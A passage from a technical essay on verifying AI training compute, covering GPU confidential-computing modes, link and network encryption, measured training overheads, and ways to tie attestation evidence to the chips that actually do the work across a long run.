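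A failed tag check causes an error inside the prover's machine. An outside verifier doesn't automatically learn of it, and a job that crashed because somebody tampered with a link may look like any other crashed job. The verifier relies mainly on signed evidence that the GPUs started in the right mode. NVIDIA's developer mode keeps the encryption on but opens the GPU's performance counters, which could reveal what the GPU is doing. GPUs in this mode fail attestation.

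Data also travels between the CPU and the GPUs, usually over PCIe, the standard connection for devices inside a server. A GPU cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the CPU puts encrypted data in a shared area called a bounce buffer, and the GPU copies it and decrypts it. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a faster method in which the hardware encrypts data as it crosses the link, without a bounce buffer. The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must support it.

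### Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted

In Hopper's ordinary confidential mode, a virtual machine can have only one GPU, so there is no traffic between GPUs to protect. Protected PCIe mode, which joins eight GPUs and four switches, encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted.

NVIDIA chose this deliberately. In the forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attack could expose data on NVLink. The reply confirmed that it could and described the mode as a trade-off between performance and security, made to meet customer demand. It added that NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may struggle to obtain equipment that can decode its signals. It also said the attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board to connect that equipment, which might slow the link or corrupt data in a way the user would notice.

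These obstacles are less reassuring if the attacker is a prover who owns thousands of servers, employs hardware engineers and wouldn't report its own corrupted data. Attesting the switches helps against altered firmware but not against a device soldered to the wires.

The mode has other restrictions. It works only on air-cooled HGX servers, NVIDIA's standard eight-GPU design, and only with all eight GPUs in the same virtual machine. GPUs can communicate only through NVIDIA's library, NCCL. One version of NCCL slowed applications by up to 10% until NVIDIA fixed it. NVIDIA's profiling tools don't work in this mode, which would hinder engineers trying to speed up a large training run.

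Pour Demain's test on eight H200s, the largest of the demonstrations for AI governance, almost certainly used this mode, because NVIDIA offers no other way to put several Hopper GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. If so, the links between its GPUs were unencrypted.

### Blackwell encrypts NVLink across eight GPUs

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware built into NVLink. According to a forum reply, it runs at or near the link's full speed.

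Blackwell GPUs were on sale well before customers could use encrypted NVLink. In August 2025, the white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur presented it as a supported mode for up to eight Blackwell GPUs. But NVIDIA's release notes from the same month listed only single-GPU support for Blackwell and described the limit of one GPU per virtual machine as temporary. A forum user who started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs found that NVLink did not appear at all, and was told that support would come in a later release. The user eventually reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with full NVLink encryption on driver version 590.

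The feature is now available. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers software for running confidential containers, lists HGX B200 and B300 servers for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. NVIDIA requires the operator to switch on confidential computing for every GPU in a server and assign them all to one virtual machine. A verifier can therefore reject a report in which only five of a server's eight GPUs are in confidential mode.

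### GB200 and GB300 racks probably lack the necessary CPU

The encryption that works in eight-GPU servers may not work in racks with the same generation of GPUs. GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks each have 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 of NVIDIA's Grace CPUs. Grace apparently cannot run the confidential virtual machine that NVIDIA's confidential mode requires. NVIDIA's table comparing Grace with its successor, Vera, lists confidential computing as not applicable for Grace and supported for Vera. A reply in the forum thread *Does the Grace CPU support Arm CCA?* attributes this to NVIDIA fixing Grace's design before Arm had finished its standard for confidential computing.

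NVIDIA's lists of supported hardware fit this explanation. They include no GB200 or GB300 racks, and the only host CPUs on them are from AMD and Intel. This is weaker evidence than the table, because the GPU list also omits Vera Rubin, which NVIDIA says supports confidential computing.

Some evidence points the other way. In the thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a user asked whether confidential computing was missing from all chips that combine Grace and Blackwell or only from the small GB10. The reply was that only the GB10 lacked it. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server manufacturer Supermicro, also presents the GB300 NVL72 alongside NVIDIA's confidential computing. Neither source explains how a confidential virtual machine would run on Grace.

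NVIDIA's table is the best evidence here, so a verifier should assume that GB200 and GB300 racks cannot run the full confidential mode unless the prover produces signed evidence that they can. This matters for frontier training because NVIDIA says that many of today's largest AI deployments run on its Blackwell racks. A developer with one of these clusters may be able to collect firmware evidence from many of its parts but not show that the links between them were protected.

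### Vera Rubin extends the design to a rack

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as one security domain, which covers its GPUs, its CPUs and the connections between them.

In its January 2026 technical description, NVIDIA says that encryption covers both NVLink, which carries traffic between GPUs, and NVLink-C2C, which joins CPUs to GPUs and to other CPUs. For PCIe devices, it lists the hardware encryption that removes the need for bounce buffers and a protocol for admitting a device to the confidential environment.

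If this works as NVIDIA describes, it would be a large improvement for a verifier. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have about 1,389 protected groups instead of 12,500, and much more of the training traffic would stay within a group. The links between racks would still need separate protection.

The design also lets technicians replace trays of processors or switches during a run without stopping the work, while NVLink reroutes traffic around the missing part. This complicates attestation because a new tray brings devices that weren't in the rack when the run started. These devices should receive keys only after passing the same checks as the old ones. A verifier would want signed evidence from each replacement, including when it joined.

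Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that Vera Rubin was entering volume production and that manufacturers were preparing systems for customers in the autumn. NVIDIA promises speeds close to those of an unencrypted rack, but its product page cites no independent test of the speed or the security. NVIDIA also warns there that results depend on the workload, platform and configuration. For now, anyone claiming that an entire Vera Rubin rack was protected during training is relying mainly on NVIDIA's assurances.

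NVIDIA also offers a Confidential Bare-Metal option, in which an AI company runs its work directly on dedicated servers. The company operates and verifies the environment itself, and the infrastructure provider stays outside the trusted boundary. This protects the company from the provider but doesn't by itself help a verifier who distrusts the company.

| System | GPUs in one protected group | NVLink traffic | Status |
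|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200, single-GPU mode | 1 | None | Available |
| HGX H100 or H200, Protected PCIe | 8, with 4 switches | Unencrypted | Available |
| HGX B200 or B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Available |
| GB200 or GB300 NVL72 | Probably none | No confirmed protection | Missing from NVIDIA's lists; sources conflict |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72, with 36 CPUs | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA's product page cites no independent test |

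### Why training needs so many encrypted messages

Encryption could slow training, and a developer will resist it if the slowdown is large. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed measurements. It covers data-parallel training, in which every GPU has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. After each batch, each GPU has its own gradients, the numbers that indicate how to adjust the model. The GPUs must combine their gradients before they continue, or their copies of the model would no longer match.

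They do this with an operation called all-reduce. For data-parallel training, NCCL usually arranges the GPUs in a ring. With three GPUs, each divides its gradients into three chunks, A, B and C. GPU 0 sends its chunk A to GPU 1, which adds its own chunk A and passes the sum to GPU 2. GPU 2 adds its own and now has the total for A. Chunks B and C travel round the ring in the same way at the same time, starting from GPU 1 and GPU 2 respectively. After two steps, each GPU has the total for one chunk. Passing these totals round the ring takes two more steps, after which every GPU has all three.

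With n GPUs, each half of the process takes n − 1 steps, for a total of 2(n − 1). At every step in confidential mode, a GPU has to encrypt and tag the chunk it sends, and decrypt and check the chunk it receives. Each GPU therefore performs two cryptographic operations per step, or 4(n − 1) for one all-reduce.

Training software doesn't wait until all the gradients are ready. PyTorch, a widely used training library, collects them in buckets and starts an all-reduce as soon as a bucket is full, while the GPU is still calculating the rest. If an iteration needs k all-reduces, each GPU performs

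4k(n − 1)

cryptographic operations. A small image model, ResNet-50, needs five all-reduces per iteration, which gives 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 operations on four GPUs. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters, needs 142, which gives 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704.

### How much slower training became

Lee and colleagues compared the time per iteration with and without encryption for two versions each of ResNet, BERT (an older language model) and GPT-2. On two GPUs, encryption made iterations take about twice as long for ResNet-50 and almost 17 times as long for GPT-2-Large. On four GPUs, iterations took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. On eight, the average rose to 16 times as long, and GPT-2-XL took almost 82 times as long, with encryption taking up 98.8% of each iteration.

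The four-GPU average is probably a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme results. Both GPT-2 models were more than 41 times slower, and the smallest slowdown was 3.29 times, so an ordinary average over the six models would be at least 16.

Encryption slowed training so much partly because it stopped the GPUs from overlapping communication with computation. Without encryption, they exchange most of their gradients while they are still computing, and the exchange takes up at most 2.6% of an iteration for GPT-2-XL. Small, frequent messages are ideal for this overlap, but each one adds a fixed overhead for encryption and checking.

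Lee and colleagues therefore tried larger buckets. Their measurements for GPT-2-XL on two GPUs show how the number of exchanges affects the total overhead. The last column gives the number of exchanges multiplied by the overhead of each, compared with the default.

| Bucket setting | Actual size of each exchange | Exchanges per iteration | Cost per exchange | Total encryption cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
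| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 36% |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 22% |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 10% |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 15% |

Almost tripling the size of an exchange, from 44 MB to 123 MB, made it take only 8% longer, so larger exchanges helped until the GPU had no spare capacity to compute tags in parallel. With the best setting, 400 MB, GPT-2-XL took 1.62 times as long as normal on two GPUs and about three times as long on four.

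NCCL can also arrange the GPUs in a tree, but this made encrypted training 1.81 times slower than the ring did. GPUs in the middle of the tree had to decrypt messages from two others and encrypt one of their own, while the rest waited.

Encryption slowed training less when the model was sharded, meaning that each GPU stored only part of it and fetched the other parts when needed. On two GPUs, encryption slowed GPT-2-XL by 21%, partly because sharded training used fewer cryptographic operations. Each iteration had three rounds of gathering parameters and two of combining gradients. A round is equivalent to half an all-reduce, so with two GPUs it requires two cryptographic operations. The total is 10 per iteration, compared with 4 × 142 × 1 = 568 in ordinary data-parallel training with the default buckets.

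Sharding is also closer to how developers train large models, because a frontier model is far too big for one GPU. But two GPUs are too few to show how the 21% would grow across a server or a rack.

### What the measurements say about newer hardware

Lee and colleagues measured these slowdowns in an emulation, because NVIDIA had not released drivers for encrypted training on several GPUs in one virtual machine. They wrote their own programs to encrypt data and compute tags on the GPU's general-purpose processors, which left less processor time for training. Blackwell has dedicated circuits for this work.

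They checked their emulation against a real H100 in confidential mode. Training times were within 16% for ResNet-50 and 13% for the larger ResNet, and differed by 1.3% on average for the language models. But this test used a single GPU, so it covered only traffic between the CPU and the GPU. It could not confirm how much encrypting traffic between GPUs slows training, which accounted for almost all of the slowdown in the main experiment.

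The small batch size also exaggerates the slowdown for GPT-2. Because memory was limited, each GPU processed only one example per iteration before exchanging gradients for the entire model. A larger batch takes longer to compute but produces the same amount of gradient data. In the tuned four-GPU test, encryption made each iteration take about three times as long, adding the time of about two unencrypted iterations. If the computation took 20 times as long and encryption added the same amount of time, each iteration would take only about 10% longer than without encryption.

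The study is therefore a poor forecast for Blackwell, but it explains why encryption in software would be impractical. Lee and colleagues cite an NVIDIA figure of 4 GB per second for encryption on the CPU. NVLink on a Rubin GPU carries 3.6 TB per second, 900 times as much, so only encryption built into the link can keep up.

NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal speed with confidential computing, but this figure is for running a model rather than training one. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5, a language model with 397 billion parameters, on an HGX B300 server with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests. Across 14 configurations, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of 3.9%. Only two configurations lost 2% or less, so 96% would be a fairer summary than 98%.

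The benchmark gives some reason for optimism about training. NVIDIA attributes the losses mainly to delays when the CPU sends work to the GPU and to slower transfers between the two, and doesn't list NVLink encryption as a significant cause. Large training batches give the GPU plenty of work at a time, which should keep the delays in sending work small. But training also exchanges gradients for the whole model, which a server answering requests never does.

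If a training run normally takes 90 days, a 3.9% loss of throughput would add less than four days. A threefold slowdown would add six months, which no frontier developer would accept. Neither study measured training with Blackwell's link encryption. A useful test would run the same sharded training job, with a realistic batch size, on eight B200s with confidential mode on and off, then repeat the comparison on a full Vera Rubin rack.

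## Encrypting the network between servers and racks

Even a fully encrypted Vera Rubin rack protects only the traffic among its own 72 GPUs, and a large cluster has hundreds or thousands of racks. NVIDIA is working with Noetra on a Japanese installation of 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough for about 382 racks. Training has to combine gradients from all the racks, and traffic between racks travels over InfiniBand or Ethernet instead of NVLink.

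If nobody authenticates this traffic, hidden GPUs could contribute gradients over it, just as they could over unprotected links inside a server.

### The direct route from one GPU to another

Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write another computer's memory without using that computer's CPU. GPUDirect RDMA extends this to the memory of GPUs. NVIDIA (2025) defines it as a direct path between a GPU and another device over PCIe, and explains how to set it up between a Blackwell GPU and a ConnectX-8 network card. In ordinary training, a bucket of gradients travels from GPU A in one rack to GPU B in another as follows:

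1. GPU A finishes the bucket and leaves it in its own memory.
2. NCCL, the library that manages the exchange, tells the network card where the bucket is and where to send it.
3. The card reads the bucket over PCIe, splits it into packets and sends them.
4. Switches forward the packets to the other rack.
5. The card there writes the data into GPU B's memory, and GPU B adds it to its own gradients.

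This route is fast because neither CPU handles the data. But without encryption, anyone with access to the PCIe connections, cards, cables or switches can read or change the gradients.

### The confidential route through the CPU

NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list GPUDirect RDMA, the direct route, as incompatible with both of Hopper's confidential modes and with Blackwell's single-GPU mode. It isn't on the notes' separate list of features that NVIDIA might enable later.

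The conflict follows from the design. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that a confidential GPU must encrypt everything that leaves it. The network card has no key, so it cannot exchange readable data with the GPU. The gradients have to take a longer route:

1. GPU A encrypts the bucket with a key it shares with its driver and writes it to a bounce buffer in the host's unprotected memory.
2. The CPU copies the bucket into the confidential virtual machine, checks its tag and decrypts it.
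3. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the bucket again, with a key it shares with the virtual machine in the other rack, and puts it where the network card can read it.
4. The card sends the encrypted bucket across the network.
5. The CPU in the other rack decrypts the bucket, encrypts it for GPU B and writes it to another bounce buffer.
6. GPU B copies the bucket and decrypts it.

Each gradient is encrypted and decrypted three times, and the CPUs perform four of these six operations. Sending gradients through the CPUs also uses up initialisation vectors on the CPU-GPU connection faster, and in some modes the operator may have to restart the virtual machine to get new keys.

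The operator has to arrange the encryption in step 3. According to a summary in NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, its design for confidential containers does not cover network security outside the protected hardware. If the operator skips step 3, the gradients cross the network in plaintext, but every GPU still passes attestation. The missing encryption would be visible only in the virtual machine's software or in the network traffic.

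The gradients are also in plaintext inside both virtual machines, so the verifier needs reference values for the communication software as well as the training program.

### NVIDIA's newer systems

The August 2025 notes predate Blackwell's eight-GPU mode, so we can't tell from them whether GPUDirect RDMA works in that mode. A prover who claims it does should be able to name a later release that supports the combination.

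NVIDIA extended confidential computing to the Grace Blackwell NVL72 in October 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). NVIDIA's older comparison table had suggested that Grace Blackwell racks could not run confidential mode. NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on the same day as the extension, which may explain how the racks can run in confidential mode if their Grace CPUs cannot host a confidential virtual machine. Google Cloud is also extending its support to machines with GB300 racks. A verifier should now treat confidential mode on these racks as announced, and ask for signed evidence that the prover switched it on. The news report does not mention encryption between racks.

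In their June 2026 abstract, Nertney and Gilson mention "NVIDIA's multi-node solution for CC" (confidential computing) for Vera Rubin, but don't explain it. The solution may simply join the trays within a rack over NVLink, and not involve the network between racks. A node usually means one computer, and a Vera Rubin rack contains several, in separate trays. The phrase also appears in a sentence about attesting a whole rack.

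NVIDIA's other published material fits this narrower reading. Its product page describes confidential computing across NVLink and doesn't mention InfiniBand, Ethernet or RDMA. The cloud company CoreWeave said in October 2026 that it intended to extend NVIDIA's confidential computing to CPUs, GPUs and "the NVIDIA NVLink fabric", starting with selected bare-metal systems. CoreWeave lists network encryption separately.

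Vera Rubin hardware is shipping, but this is not evidence that a confidential network between racks has shipped. MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC* reports that NVIDIA was making more than 1,000 racks a month and that Amazon and Google Cloud were using them in production.

| System | GPUDirect RDMA in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Hopper, one GPU | Incompatible (August 2025) |
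| Hopper, eight GPUs with Protected PCIe | Incompatible (August 2025) |
| Blackwell, one GPU | Incompatible (August 2025) |
| Blackwell, eight GPUs | Unclear; the notes predate this mode |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | Unclear; confidential computing announced in October 2026 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Unclear; the product page covers NVLink only |

Until NVIDIA documents a way to protect traffic between racks, a verifier should assume that the prover has to build one, and should examine it as a custom system.

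### How slow the CPU route is

Lee and colleagues cite a speed of 4 GB per second for encryption on a CPU, which is far below the speed of a modern network card. NVIDIA specifies 1.6 terabits per second per GPU for the ConnectX-9 cards in a Vera Rubin rack. That is 200 GB per second, 50 times the CPU figure.

Suppose each rack trains a full copy of a model with a trillion parameters, and each gradient takes two bytes. The GPUs in a rack first add their gradients over NVLink, which leaves 2 TB to combine with the other racks, or about 28 GB per GPU. If the racks form a ring, each GPU sends almost twice this amount, about 56 GB. This takes 0.28 seconds at 200 GB per second and 14 seconds at 4 GB per second. At the slower speed, an iteration that normally lasts ten seconds would last about 24, unless the GPUs could compute during the exchange.

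The factor of 50 is approximate, because it compares a network card's specification with a CPU figure from January 2025 or earlier. More CPU cores would also reduce it by encrypting different messages in parallel. If one core handles 4 GB per second, 50 cores can perform one cryptographic operation at the card's full speed. But in a ring every GPU sends and receives at the same time, so its CPU has to perform two operations on outgoing gradients and two on incoming ones. Those four operations take 200 cores per GPU, or 400 per CPU in a Vera Rubin rack, which has two GPUs for each CPU.

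Newer cores may be much faster. If each could encrypt 20 GB per second, 80 would be enough, although the training software also needs CPU time. Memory speed could then become the limit, because the host writes each gradient to memory and reads it back several times. Dedicated encryption hardware would help far more than extra cores.

The verifier can use this bottleneck as a quick plausibility check. If a prover claims to have trained on thousands of Hopper GPUs in confidential mode at nearly normal speed, the verifier should ask how the gradients travelled between servers. Either the training method needed unusually little traffic, or confidential mode was probably off for at least part of the run.

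### Where to encrypt instead

A network card with its own encryption circuits can encrypt packets at line rate, the full speed of the link, and the receiving card decrypts them. The switches in between can read only the addresses and other routing information. But the gradients are in plaintext inside both cards and on the PCIe connections that lead to them. A confidential GPU doesn't send plaintext over PCIe, so this method on its own doesn't reopen the direct route.

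Both cards need attestation, because altered firmware could copy gradients before encrypting them. NVIDIA runs a public web service that provides the certificates for this. The verifier should also check each card's configuration, since encryption may be switched off.

In Vera Rubin racks, the BlueField-4 processor matters as well as the network card. NVIDIA describes a system called BlueField Astra, in which this separate processor configures the ConnectX-9 cards and controls all of a node's network traffic. The host's operating system cannot interfere with these settings. This protects a cloud provider from its tenants, but the BlueField-4 runs the provider's own software, which is the prover's software if the developer owns the data centre. The verifier would therefore need a hash of the approved control software as well as NVIDIA's reference values for the firmware.

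The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine give a PCIe device access to protected memory, but only after checking the device's evidence and locking its configuration. A companion standard, Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the two together as a faster alternative to bounce buffers for GPUs.

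For network traffic, the network card would also have to support TDISP. The gradients could then reach the card without the CPU encrypting them in software. They would be in plaintext only inside the chips that handle them, including the card, so the verifier would also attest the card. TDISP and IDE protect data only inside the server, so the card would still have to encrypt packets before they leave.

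On Ethernet, the network protocol can encrypt the data in several ways. MACsec encrypts each link separately, so every switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next link. The gradients are therefore in plaintext inside each switch, and the verifier has to attest every switch. IPsec can encrypt from one end of the route to the other, so the verifier doesn't have to attest the switches. The Ultra Ethernet specification, an industry design for AI and scientific computing networks, also includes optional end-to-end encryption.

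InfiniBand's partition keys are labels that determine which machines may communicate. Despite their name, they don't encrypt anything. In June 2026, NVIDIA announced security profiles on its *Networking / Communications* blog that make it easier to separate customers on one InfiniBand network. This separation is useful to a cloud provider, but a prover who administers the network can change which machines belong to which group.

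*In the GPU.* Two GPUs in different racks could share a key and encrypt the gradients they send each other. Any network card could then carry the data by RDMA without being able to read it or alter it unnoticed. This would be best for a verifier, who would not need to trust any card or switch with the contents. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs already have encryption circuits for moving data to and from the CPU's memory. NVIDIA would still have to provide a way for distant GPUs to agree on keys, and show that the circuits can keep up with the network.

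| Encryption between racks | Where gradients are in plaintext | What to attest besides the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU software | GPUs and confidential virtual machines | CPUs and the communication software |
| Network card only | GPUs, PCIe connections, host memory if used, and cards | Hosts, cards and any processor that controls them |
| Network card with TDISP and IDE | GPUs, cards, and CPUs if data passes through them | CPUs, cards and any processor that controls them |
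| MACsec on each link | Hosts or cards, and every switch | The same devices, plus every switch |
| GPU to GPU | GPUs only | Whatever distributes the keys |

Card encryption with TDISP and IDE is the most realistic of these for the next few years, since it builds on existing standards. A verifier should still ask for a test of the whole path, because components that each support TDISP and IDE may not work together.

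### Switches that add gradients

Some switches add up gradients as well as forward packets. In this process, called in-network reduction, each GPU sends its gradients to a switch, which returns the total. When there are too many GPUs for one switch, several switches can form a tree.

Compared with a large ring, in-network reduction nearly halves the traffic each participant sends. Each sends its gradients only once, whereas in a ring of n participants each sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of its gradients, or 1.998 times for a ring of 1,000.

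The switch cannot add gradients that the GPUs or cards have encrypted end to end. AES-GCM scrambles every message with a different pseudo-random sequence, so the sum of two encrypted gradients is meaningless and its authentication tag is wrong. The operator can give the switches the keys, but then the gradients are in plaintext inside the switches, and the verifier has to attest every switch that adds them.

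A different kind of encryption would let a switch add numbers it cannot read. Suppose GPU 1 has 5, GPU 2 has 7, and all sums keep only the last two digits (arithmetic modulo 100). GPU 1 adds a secret mask of 40 and sends 45. GPU 2 adds a mask of 90 and sends 97. The switch adds these to get 42. The GPUs hold the sum of the masks, 30, and subtract it to get 12, the correct sum. Real gradients are fractions, so the GPUs would first have to convert them to whole numbers.

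Masking keeps the gradients secret but doesn't authenticate them. If the switch adds an extra 3, the GPUs get 15 instead of 12 and can't detect the change. Masking alone therefore doesn't prevent a hidden cluster from contributing to training this way, which is the verifier's main concern.

The simplest solution is to turn in-network reduction off between racks. In the trillion-parameter example, this would add about 0.14 seconds to a ten-second iteration, or 1.4%, if the network ran at full speed. That small slowdown is worth accepting because it removes thousands of switches from the list of trusted devices. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode already rules out a similar feature inside the server. NVIDIA's notes list the driver's multicast functions as unsupported, and NCCL needs those functions to make NVLink switches add gradients.

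### One run across several data centres

Encryption between data centres should slow training less than encryption between racks, because each site can add up its own gradients first. Suppose two sites, each with 50,000 GPUs, train the trillion-parameter model together and send each other 2 TB per iteration. To finish the exchange in one second, at 4 GB per second per core and four operations per gradient, each site needs 2,000 CPU cores. That is about a third of a core for each of its 6,250 eight-GPU servers.

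The route through the CPU, which is far too slow between racks, could therefore be good enough between sites. Encryption would add little to the delay caused by distance, since light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through optical fibre. The long-distance link is more likely to be the bottleneck.

Operators already encrypt such links. CoreWeave, for example, uses MACsec on the backbone that connects its sites. This protects customers against somebody who taps the fibre, but the operator controls the routers at each end of a link, and those routers still handle plaintext. A verifier who distrusts the operator needs encryption that starts and ends in attested machines.

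The verifier also has to agree on one list of devices for all the sites and collect evidence from each. Otherwise, an undeclared third site could send gradients over the same backbone. Machines at the declared sites should accept connections only from devices on the list, and the verifier should check the software that enforces this. If the sites belong to different companies or are in different countries, the verifier may need separate agreements to inspect them.

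### The largest measurement

Public measurements of confidential training were made on far fewer GPUs than a frontier run uses. The emulation by Lee and colleagues used at most eight, and NVIDIA's benchmark did not cover training. Measurements at larger scale may exist, but a prover that claims encryption slowed its 100,000-GPU run by only a few per cent is extrapolating from the emulation by a factor of 12,500, unless it can show its own measurements.

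## Showing that the attested chips are the ones doing the work, for the whole run

A GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the chips the GPU exchanges gradients with, even when every link is encrypted. So 100,000 valid reports show that 100,000 genuine GPUs exist, but not that they form one cluster.

Binding has to rule out two ways of cheating. The prover could leave the attested GPUs idle and train on other machines, though few companies would waste that many GPUs. It would be cheaper to do most of the training on the attested GPUs and add some hidden ones.

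### Relay and substitution

Nertney and Gilson name two attacks that binding should prevent. In a relay attack, a device that would fail the check forwards the verifier's nonce to one that would pass, then returns that device's report as its own. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the report is new. In a substitution attack, an approved device passes the check, and the prover then connects a different device in its place.

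The main defence is to tie each communication key to a device's evidence. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. It is a public draft from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. As in the design by Trask and colleagues, the signed report identifies the device's public key. A machine that presents another device's report doesn't have the matching private key, so it can't complete the connection. It could forward the encrypted traffic to the attested device, but then the attested device would still be doing the work.

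The draft ties GPUs to the same connection by requiring the GPU's nonce to be computed from the same inputs as the CPU's, such as the verifier's nonce and the hash of the host's public key. The verifier can recompute the GPU's nonce, and a report that the GPU signed for another host won't match. The host could still send the right nonce to a GPU in another building, so the driver also has to check that the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session has the same certificate as the GPU in the report.

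Any equipment that decrypts and re-encrypts traffic breaks this tie, because it presents its own key to the other end instead of the attested device's. With MACsec, this happens at every switch. The tie also depends on attesting the host software, which could otherwise leak the private key.

Spina and colleagues exclude physical attacks on chips, as Gu and colleagues did, so binding works only while the prover cannot extract the chips' keys.

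### Clusters that mix attested and hidden chips

Baker and colleagues consider a prover who builds a cluster from both compliant and malicious chips. The compliant chips keep signed records of their work, while the malicious ones exchange data without recording it. A malicious CPU could also send unrecorded instructions to a compliant GPU, so attesting only the GPUs is not enough.

Baker and colleagues suggest having the compliant chips screen their peers. The verifier signs a certificate for each approved chip, and the approved chips exchange data only with peers that present one. A hidden GPU has no certificate, so the approved chips never add its gradients to theirs.

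These certificates should expire quickly. Spina and colleagues recommend that a machine's credentials last no more than two to three times the interval between its checks, or two to three hours if the checks are hourly. When a GPU fails a check or stops responding, the verifier doesn't renew its certificate. But connections between GPUs can stay open much longer than a certificate lasts, so the communication software has to close them when the certificate expires.

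Some training software already has a suitable place for this check. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which software on the CPUs adds and removes groups of GPUs from the gradient exchange while training continues. The same software could refuse any group without valid certificates. The verifier would need a hash of this software, since a prover could otherwise delete the check unnoticed.

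Certificates stop hidden GPUs from joining the exchange directly, but those GPUs could still write their gradients to a file that the approved training program reads. In Spina and colleagues' framework, the host reports its outgoing network connections, which are compared with an approved list. This could reveal a link to an undeclared machine, but the list covers ordinary internet protocols and might miss RDMA traffic, which bypasses the operating system. Spina and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that such monitoring cannot detect data hidden inside permitted connections.

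### Comparing the roster with the cables

Baker and colleagues also suggest that a cluster's main CPU record every chip's identity in a signed certificate. Anyone can then see whether the prover has added or left out a chip.

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs a larger version of this list, with a roster covering all 262,500 sources of evidence. Each entry should give the device's identifier, the hash of its public key, its approved firmware, its server and rack, and the dates it joined and left. The verifier and the prover should both sign every new version. If each version also contains a hash of the previous one, neither party can change an earlier version without the other being able to detect it.

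The roster should also record each GPU's position in the training job. In Meta's system, every GPU has a rank, a number that determines which GPUs in other groups it exchanges gradients with. If the job has 100,000 ranks but the roster has 99,200 active GPUs, 800 GPUs are taking part that aren't on the roster.

Next, the verifier compares the roster with the physical connections. NVIDIA's software already does this inside one type of server, a Hopper system with eight GPUs and four switches. NVIDIA says the tool counts the devices and confirms that each is in the right mode before collecting evidence. It also says that, once the switches pass attestation, the tool checks that the devices are connected as expected before setting the GPUs to their ready state. The verifier of a whole cluster would need similar checks on thousands of switches in different racks.

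A verifier can roughly check where GPUs are by timing messages between them. In the network that Salpekar and colleagues describe, latency is 7 times as high between racks in the same zone as within a rack, 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. A relay can add delay but not remove it, so a GPU in another building can't imitate one in the same rack. Congestion also adds delay, so the verifier should use the fastest of many measurements. To check connections that must stay in place, Baker and colleagues suggest occasional challenges, electronic measurements or tamper-evident cameras.

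### When to repeat the checks

A check at startup doesn't cover the rest of the run, because the prover could later restart some GPUs with different firmware or move them to another job. The verifier can repeat the checks on several schedules.

**Checks at fixed intervals are predictable**, so the prover can swap firmware between them. Suppose a GPU needs ten minutes to restart with different firmware and rejoin the job. Between two hourly checks, the prover must do this twice, first to install the altered firmware and then to restore the approved version. That leaves 40 minutes of altered operation in every hour, whereas checks every 20 minutes would leave no time for it.

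**Random checks prevent this planning.** If checks come at unpredictable times, once an hour on average, altered firmware that runs on one GPU for d hours escapes them all with probability e^(−d), which is 51% for 40 minutes. If the prover alters ten GPUs for 40 minutes each and the verifier times each GPU's checks independently, the chance that all ten escape is about 0.1%. The verifier also has to set a response deadline shorter than the time a restart takes, or the prover could restore the approved firmware before answering.

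Baker and colleagues warn that random queries may not work if the cluster has no connection to the outside world. A sealed device inside the building could then send the nonces on the verifier's behalf, as long as the prover can't read its schedule.

**Checks on every restart cover the moments when firmware can most easily change.** Spina and colleagues treat each reboot as a new session, so the machine must go through a full attestation again before the verifier accepts it. But a prover could restart a machine without reporting it, so the verifier needs a way to detect this.

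| When each GPU gives evidence | What can escape | GPU reports over 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| At the start only | Any later change | 1 GB |
| Every hour, on the hour | A change that the prover reverses before the next check | 2.2 TB |
| At random, once an hour on average | A short change on a few GPUs | 2.2 TB |
| On every restart | A restart that nobody reports | Depends on the number of restarts |

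A verifier should check every GPU at the start, at random times and after every restart.

### What MITRE's draft adds

The framework divides evidence into three layers, which cover the hardware and firmware, the software that the operator loads, and the behaviour of the running system. It checks the first two mainly when a machine boots or the operator installs new software. It recommends checking the running system every 60 seconds by default, though operators can change the interval. In each check, the machine looks for changes to the core of the operating system, unexpected programs and unusual connections.

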